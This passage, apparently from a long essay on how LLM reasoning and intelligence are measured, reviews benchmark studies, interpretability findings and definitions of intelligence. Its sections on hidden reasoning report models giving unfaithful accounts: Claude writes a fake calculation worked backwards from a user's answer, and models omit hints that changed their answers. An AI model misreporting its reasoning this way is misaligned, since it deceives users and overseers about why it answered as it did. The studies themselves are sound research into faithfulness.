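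Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave GPT-4o and three older models the drawing code for pulley systems and asked by how much each system multiplied the force of a pull. The models were right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and their estimates rose with the number of pulleys. They could usually tell a working system from one with randomly scattered parts, scoring 0.8 on a measure where 1 is perfect. When Robertson and Wolff instead connected the false system's parts in a way that transferred no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about what guessing would give. Without this last test, the models would have seemed to understand much more about pulleys than they did.

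Millière and Rathkopf think AI researchers are alert to misleading successes but not to misleading failures. They call this anthropocentric bias, which means holding LLMs to human standards without justifying those standards. One form, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence. For example, a researcher can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or by checking which sentence it gives a higher probability. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to judge sentences, which is a separate skill. In another case, people beat LLMs at complicated nested sentences, but the people had received training and feedback. The models did as well as people or better once their prompts included a few examples.

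The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a machine's competence because its method differs from the human one. A model can add if it gets correct sums by a general method, even a strange one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for a related mistake, judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence. People make this mistake when they demand near-perfect grammar from a model but excuse human errors as slips.

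The phrase "under ideal conditions" lets a model's defenders blame any failure on conditions that were not ideal. The best safeguard is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can use more or less computation before answering a question. It had to complete the sentence "I had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big", about someone putting glow sticks in jars. After a few steps of computation it favoured "jars", and after more steps it favoured "glow sticks". The network and the question were the same both times, so too little computation had caused the error.

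### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. It filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, then ran 25 models on them. In the letter-writing problem, James might become Maria and three pages might become five, but the steps to the answer stayed the same.

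Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and problems with more clauses were harder. The drop from the original was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models. Contamination would explain this pattern, but it would also appear if the original questions happened to be slightly easier. The 25 results are also not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions.

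Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much each model's score varied between versions. The gap between best and worst was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model had an 80% chance of solving any problem, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points. The variation does show that such a model solves a problem with some numbers and fails with others, but its average score already suggested this.

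Their most striking result came from adding one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In the problem about James, the added clause might be that five of the pages were shorter than usual, which could lead a model to subtract five from 624. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, even when the prompt included worked examples with similar distractions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. The results are good evidence that the models of 2024 often used numbers just because they appeared in the question. They are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, since people also tend to assume that a teacher mentions a number for a reason. A fair comparison would need pupils' scores on the same questions.

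### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, a group at Apple that included some of the same researchers applied the idea to reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

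The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and most attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size. Ordinary LLMs matched or outperformed reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

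*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, made two main objections. One was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the software marked the models wrong for not finding a solution.

The other objection concerned the length of the answers. To move *n* discs, the player must move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and move the *n* − 1 back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move, and most models in the experiment had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

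| Discs | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable statistics. The correct programs are also weak evidence of reasoning, because the task is a standard exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

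Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In a revised version they dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that models start failing at seven or eight discs, far below the limit, and that with eight discs the first wrong move comes at around move 40 of 255. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes early and suggested that models stop because they predict that the answer will be too long. That may explain answers that break off, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

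Small slips accumulating over a long list do not fully explain it either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five discs almost every time. If it completed the 31 moves for five discs 95% of the time and slipped at a constant rate, it should have completed the 255 moves for eight discs about 66% of the time. Its accuracy at eight discs was far lower, so the moves must have become harder to get right as the stack grew.

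In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the suspected obstacle by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of it took turns, they did worse, often moving discs back and forth endlessly.

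The results for River Crossing were very different. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that had solutions, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this gets everyone over in 197 trips without separating any actor from their agent. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs, but the boat held three, so this method does not work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which had defeated most of the models in the Apple study.

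The evidence from large River Crossing puzzles is not valid, but the Tower of Hanoi result mostly holds. Reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by writing out each move, even when given the procedure. Whether this shows a lack of competence depends on which competence is in question. If it is understanding how to solve the puzzle, listing hundreds of moves is an auxiliary demand, and many people who understand the solution would also make a mistake. But listing the moves directly tests whether a model can follow instructions exactly for a long time. Neither interpretation supports some readers' conclusion that the models did not reason at all.

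### Ordering problems and invented languages

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to build the distinction into the test. Their software generates a line of people and describes it in shuffled sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version of the problem rewords some of the sentences, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", without changing the answer. A model meets their condition for competence only if it answers both versions of every problem in the family correctly, however long the line.

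The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a smaller version of each, and two Qwen models on 200 pairs of problems at each of nine sizes, from 4 to 1,024 people. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In about a third of the pairs, it got one wording right and the other wrong, which the usual single score would have hidden.

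A person reading 1,023 shuffled sentences would also make mistakes, so a condition that allows no mistakes risks anthropofabulation. But some of the models' errors do not look like lapses of attention. When "in front of" and "behind" were replaced with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78% of the original questions, although the correct answer was yes only half the time. This bias toward yes depends on vocabulary that is irrelevant to the logic.

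Jiang and Zhai also gave the six models little or no chance to work the problem out, because they set GPT-5 to minimal reasoning and turned the Qwen models' reasoning off. When they varied the amount of reasoning in a newer model, GPT-5.4, its accuracy on the original versions rose from 77.1% with none to 99.9% with the most. Too little computation therefore caused much of the failure, as in the example of the glow sticks. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at its highest setting still got only 65% of the reworded versions right, compared with 94% of the originals, though this test also changed how the problems were presented.

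The test measures long chains of inference less well than the length of the line suggests. The person at the front appears in only one sentence, as being in front of someone, so a model that finds that sentence can ignore the other 1,022. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut, with which a model could succeed without putting the line in order. A model that fails has trouble finding or reading a sentence, or applying a simple rule to it.

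*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* used constructed languages to rule out shallow success in a different way. Their rules made the correct answer look unlike ordinary text, so a model following familiar word patterns would get it wrong. The models tested were GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model with no training in following instructions, and Qwen with and without a chain of thought. Each produced 50 outputs per rule.

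One experiment gave the models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One prompt included the list but asked for an ordinary English story, while another asked for a story in a new language built from those pairs. A model that echoed its prompt would use the rare pairs about equally in both stories. In GPT-4o's typical output, they made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English story and 57% in the new language. Another rule required a second, unrelated verb after each verb, and all the models chose less related second verbs when told to. In a translation task whose answers shared no characters with the prompt, some models produced answers that matched the key exactly.

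The experimenters searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models had almost certainly not memorised the answers. The results are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can only reuse surface patterns. They do not show, and were not meant to show, that models follow new rules reliably. Llama often used the rare pairs no more when told to than when it had only seen them. Jiang and Zhai found a similar weakness with invented words for directions. Even when the prompt explained how the words were related, accuracy on the reworded problems was 54.6%, barely better than guessing.

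The two studies are compatible, because a model can represent a rule and still fail to apply it when the wording or length of the problem changes. According to the constructed-language paper, the familiar continuation is usually also the correct answer on ordinary benchmarks, so a model can score well either by working out the answer or by producing the familiar continuation.

### Problems with no answer key

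A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the best possible arrangement also approaches 1.

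The model proved that it need not. For infinitely many values of *n*, its construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + b√−1 where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and used results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable ones exist. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

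The Jacobian conjecture was disproved two months later. It concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture held that if such a function is reversible locally, meaning that points very close together never end up in the same place, it must be reversible everywhere. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Ramos and colleagues verified the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

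The mathematician Terence Tao gives the function in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that it is locally reversible. But (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by substitution, so the result doesn't determine a single starting point. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions. The two-dimensional case remains open.

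Tao also explains why trying functions at random would almost never have found this one. For a function of this kind to be locally reversible, 1,329 coefficients must all come out as zero. Three general polynomials of the same degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each.

Both cases rule out recall of a stored answer about as firmly as possible. The training text contained no disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and most mathematicians who wrote about it believed it was true. A few days after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that the problem was still open and that no counterexample had been found. A model that could only retrieve stored answers would have practically no chance of producing either result, so the likelihood ratio in favour of some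 other explanation is very large. GSM1k could not provide evidence this strong because its problems closely imitate old ones.

A sceptic could still say that the models recalled the techniques. Specialists already knew the number theory in the first proof well, although nobody had expected it to apply to this problem. But mathematicians also solve problems by combining known ideas in new ways. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who doubted that the LLMs of 2024 could reason, defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They stressed novelty because it separates reasoning from memorisation and mimicry. By that definition, it is very hard to describe the Erdős proof as anything but reasoning.

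The results are much weaker evidence of breadth. OpenAI found the proof while testing its model on a collection of Erdős problems. People chose the problems, and one success does not show how many attempts failed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come from problems Erdős posed, so those successes may not be typical even of mathematics. Mathematics is also unusual in allowing proposed answers to be checked conclusively, so a system can try many ideas and discard the bad ones. A model that is good at this may be no better than others at jobs where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is right, such as deciding why a pupil is struggling.

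It is also uncertain how the models found their answers. OpenAI published an abridged version of its model's chain of thought, but a chain of thought may not reflect how a model actually reached its answer. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen write in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the Jacobian counterexample came without an explanation. They could account for the combinations of variables in it but not for the coefficients. Tao describes a more geometric route. A cubic polynomial that is the product of three different linear factors can be split into one linear and one quadratic factor in three ways, so three different pairs of factors usually multiply to give the same cubic. With suitable restrictions, this multiplication becomes the counterexample. Tao's account explains why the counterexample works, but Fable may have found it in some other way.

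## Whether machines reach answers the way people do

A right answer seldom reveals the route to it, and this is as true of a simple sum as of the Jacobian counterexample.

### Answers, errors and steps

A machine can resemble people in three ways. It can give the same answers as people. It can also do worse on the problems people find hard and make the same mistakes. Finally, it can go through the same sequence of internal steps, whatever it is made of.

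When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for 36 + 59, it answers 95. Anthropic traced two parallel paths behind this answer. One adds rough values, something near 36 and something near 60, to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be fairly poor, since anything between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones to make 15, carry the 1 and add the tens.

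Both methods give 95, so the answer doesn't show which one was used. A single mistake might not show it either, because a child who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a machine that used Claude's method but estimated 88. A large collection of mistakes would be more informative. Forgetting to carry can't turn 95 into 105, and it doesn't change the answer to 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. A bad estimate could change that answer from 83 to 73 or 93.

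Animal research has the same difficulty. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. The paper argues that this did not show that pigeons could reason flexibly outside the task.

An unusual method can still be a good one. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude also used the last-digit part of its method in text that contained no written sum, such as citations of a journal founded around 1960, where the volume number helps predict the year. When they replaced the component for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if Claude was using that component to add. Claude's way of adding is therefore fairly general. Whether a machine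 works the way people do still matters for knowing when to trust it. Someone who knows which mistakes her colleagues make knows when to check their work, but this helps her with a machine only if its mistakes are similar.

It is also unclear how unusual Claude's method is. Anthropic compared it with the method taught in schools, not with measurements of people doing sums in their heads. Many adults don't carry digits either, and might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1.

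### Judging the news

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, whose expert staff assess outlets by fixed rules. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on those it considered reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

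The models may have learned the reputations of many of these outlets in training. Gemini scored 0.78 when given only the web address and 0.86 when given the homepage, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect).

Loru and colleagues compared how 50 people in Rome and a set of software agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash judged Italian news sites. Each person and agent chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, whereas people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to tone and writing style than Gemini did.

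On the 27 sites that both Gemini and people judged, Gemini identified the unreliable ones but struggled to recognize the reliable ones. People's verdicts were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. Gemini judged 77% of the sites that people thought reliable to be unreliable.

The models in this study matched experts, and Gemini, like professional fact-checkers, used ownership as a criterion. Gemini differed from untrained people in both its verdicts and its criteria. How humanlike a model appears therefore depends on which people researchers compare it with. Marcus and his co-authors, one of whom worked on the study, misleadingly cite it as a case in which models often matched human evaluators while using different criteria.

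Loru and colleagues also suggest that people judge accuracy by understanding the content, while models rely on associations between words. Their experiment did not test this. Gemini ranked its criteria after seeing only the site's address, so the ranking is not a record of what determined its verdicts. The people's near-random verdicts are also weak evidence of careful deliberation.

Models can also be less easily swayed than people. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Some comments were labelled as written by a person, an AI or both. The labels biased people's judgements of fallacies more than the models', so a model that copied people's errors would have been a worse judge of arguments.

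Developers can also train a model to copy human choices, good and bad. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They presented it as a foundation model of human cognition, a single general model for many tasks. Critics object that predicting behavior is not the same as explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is about the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science, and another critique describes Centaur in its title as "a model without a theory".

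The objection is valid but limited. A model could learn which choices go with which situations without learning how people make them, just as a waiter who has served the same customer for years can predict her order without sharing her tastes or knowing why she avoids fish. This explanation of the model's success becomes less plausible if it also predicts people's mistakes in experiments very different from those it learned from, because a record of past choices would be little help there. Even then, showing that the model decides the way people do would require comparing its internal steps with independent evidence about people's, such as how long they take over each decision.

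### Rules for coloured grids

Asking for the rule behind an answer gives better evidence of the steps that led to it. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with 480 puzzles from a benchmark called ConceptARC (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). Each puzzle is built around a simple idea, such as "inside" or "above". It shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The group asked models for both the finished grid and the rule, and gave them the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. It compared the results with data from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

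OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 77.1% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. Beger and colleagues read the rules and judged whether each captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or did not fit them at all. The table covers only correct answers, and the models could run Python programs.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Could not classify |
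|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input, and a person described the rule that way. The input represents each colour with an arbitrary digit. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and take the second smallest of them. This happened to give the right colour, but it would fail if the middle colour had a different digit.

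About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because nobody could classify about a fifth of the rules people gave. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise to 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is an extreme assumption, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 points.

People also had no digits to exploit, since they saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts with rows of numbers. Beger and colleagues did test how much the digits matter for a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC-AGI-1, the harder benchmark that inspired ConceptARC. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as ! or &, which leaves the puzzle unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs to 63.2% and 67.1%. GPT-5.2's performance apparently depended partly on the usual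 notation, probably because it had trained on similar puzzles.

The models did much worse when the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits, but they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Even with Python, o3 completed only 29.2% of the grids correctly, yet it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Many of its failures came from misreading the picture, for example getting the size of the grid wrong. Someone who looked only at the scores would overestimate how humanlike o3's reasoning was with digits and underestimate it with pictures.

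All this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, but a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule. Claude's story about carrying the 1 also matches its answer of 95. It is more persuasive that the rules usually matched the wrong grids too, because a rule made up afterwards would be less likely to predict a particular mistake. The shortcut rules also leave out the middle of the row, which a model imitating human explanations would mention.

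A model may not have one settled method. When the group ran 48 of the puzzles three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

### Steps inside the network

Tracing a network's computations is the most direct way to study its steps, and those steps are sometimes familiar. Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is. The network first represented Texas and then connected it with Austin, as a person probably would. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, Claude answered Sacramento, so it had been using the intermediate step.

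In another test, Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The network represented "rabbit" before Claude began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed that representation, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

The same network can therefore reach one answer by humanlike steps and another by unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a researcher needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method cannot yet trace a reasoning model's computation through thousands of words of text.

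Examining a model's internal computation can sometimes show that its written steps are misleading. Claude was asked to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. It could not work out the cosine directly, but the user had mentioned getting 4 as the final answer. Claude wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but inside the network it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get an intermediate value of 0.8. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine, Claude did calculate the root.

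### Hints that models leave out

Researchers can look for the same behaviour without examining the network's internals. They ask a question twice, once with a hint, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. This tests one part of what Nwadike and colleagues call faithfulness.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints to questions, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B". When asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, a reasoning model in the Qwen family correctly chose the Mississippian culture without the hint but switched to the Hohokam with it. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor. In another, it simply stated that the Hohokam were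 the mound builders.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Chua and Evans suspect that training explains the gap. Developers rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers, but they often train other models to write whole replies that score well with an automated judge. That judge may score a confident argument higher than a reply that admits deferring to someone. No model did well on every cue, however. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the models that changed their answers almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

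In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reported higher figures from a larger test on newer models. The test used six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged a hint from a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but a hint presented as their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

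These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in an earlier study and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The judge also matters. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% when Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether it had acknowledged a hint, but 98.9% under a procedure that searched for key phrases first and consulted other models only in unclear cases. Comparisons between models assessed by the same judge are more trustworthy than any single figure.

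Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words such as "professor". These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. He takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence of a hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will often miss what influenced it.

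The hint tests show that a chain of thought can read like human reasoning and still omit the deciding factor. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the hints are artificial and the models could answer most of the questions without them.

### People misreport their reasoning too

People's explanations of how they reached an answer are not always reliable either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, shoppers had to pick the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but when asked, nearly all denied that its position had influenced them.

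If giving a false account of how an answer was reached proved that no reasoning lay behind it, much human thought would not count as reasoning. Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 is therefore no evidence that it cannot add. Nor is it evidence that Claude is unlike people, who might also describe the method they learned at school after using a quicker one.

But two systems can both give false accounts and have little else in common. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do sums separately, without explanations to follow. Experiments on Claude can't show whether anything similar explains the shoppers' mistake.

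The comparison with the shoppers also fits Claude's sum better than it fits a chain of thought, because the shoppers and Claude both gave their explanations afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it may be a better record of how the answer was reached than a person's recollection, even if it leaves out a hint.

Nisbett and Wilson could check the shoppers' explanations because the stockings were identical, so a preference for one position could not be due to quality. Chua and Evans made a similar check by adding a professor's opinion and seeing the answer change. No one has checked the rules people gave for the ConceptARC puzzles in this way, and some of those may also be explanations they thought of afterwards. Researchers could test this by changing something irrelevant in the pictures, such as the colours, and seeing whether people's accuracy falls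 as GPT-5.2's did when symbols replaced the digits.

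## Intelligence as efficient learning

Researchers can also compare machines with people by how well or how quickly each learns something new, regardless of the steps involved. Two definitions of intelligence based on learning can rank the same two machines differently, because only one definition accounts for how much practice each machine has had.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. (Shane Legg is the researcher who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel.) They express this as a formula:

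Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
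- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

As an example with invented figures, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and the third is chess. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A chess computer that earns a reward of 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. A simple learning program that earns 0.6 in each of the other two environments and nothing at chess scores about 0.094. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have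 led to rewards.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because finding K(μ) would require knowing which short programs produce a description of the environment and which run forever. No general method can determine this. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as a major limitation of the definition. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating Υ by testing an agent on a random sample of environments.

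The formula also depends on a reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. In a language with chess built in, chess might take 2 bits to describe and the other two environments 5 and 7. The chess computer would then score 0.25 and the learning program about 0.023, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a badly chosen machine can put any computable strategy arbitrarily close to the top of the scale. It can also put AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to be optimal, arbitrarily close to the bottom. Such machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter knew of no agreed way to exclude them.

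According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the weighting also makes environments of 100 bits or fewer determine almost all of an agent's score, although nearly every environment is more complex than that.

### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, thought it a mistake to equate intelligence with skill, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, each task contributes:

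skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, and information counts again if a slow learner has to see it again. Generalisation difficulty is the part of a good solution that is found in neither the initial system nor the simplest solution to the practice problems. It is zero if that simplest solution also works on the test. The system's intelligence is its average learning efficiency over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

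Suppose two programs become equally good at a new board game, one after a hundred practice games and the other after ten million. Say both have a skill of 0.9 and priors of 0.1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. If the fast learner's experience is 0.4 and the slow learner's is 1.9, the fast one scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9 and the slow one scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.225. By Chollet's measure, the fast learner is four times as intelligent.

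The result on Legg and Hutter's measure depends on when the test begins. If both programs start as beginners, the slow one loses rewards while it learns, but they do equally well at this game once both have finished practising, because the formula doesn't account for how an agent acquired its abilities. This difference matters a great deal for LLMs, which normally take tests after training.

Chollet's formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and someone has to decide which tasks count. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Most people would call a mathematician intelligent if she solved problems nobody else could, even if she had taken decades to learn how. Under Chollet's formula, the high generalisation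 difficulty of such problems would raise her score, but the decades of learning would lower it.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F∗ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, prefers to define intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, including energy and data. He describes an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as broadly as a human scientist. It would have to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. Bennett objects that Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, treats intelligence as a property of software alone, when what software achieves also depends on its hardware and environment.

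### The three ARC-AGI tests

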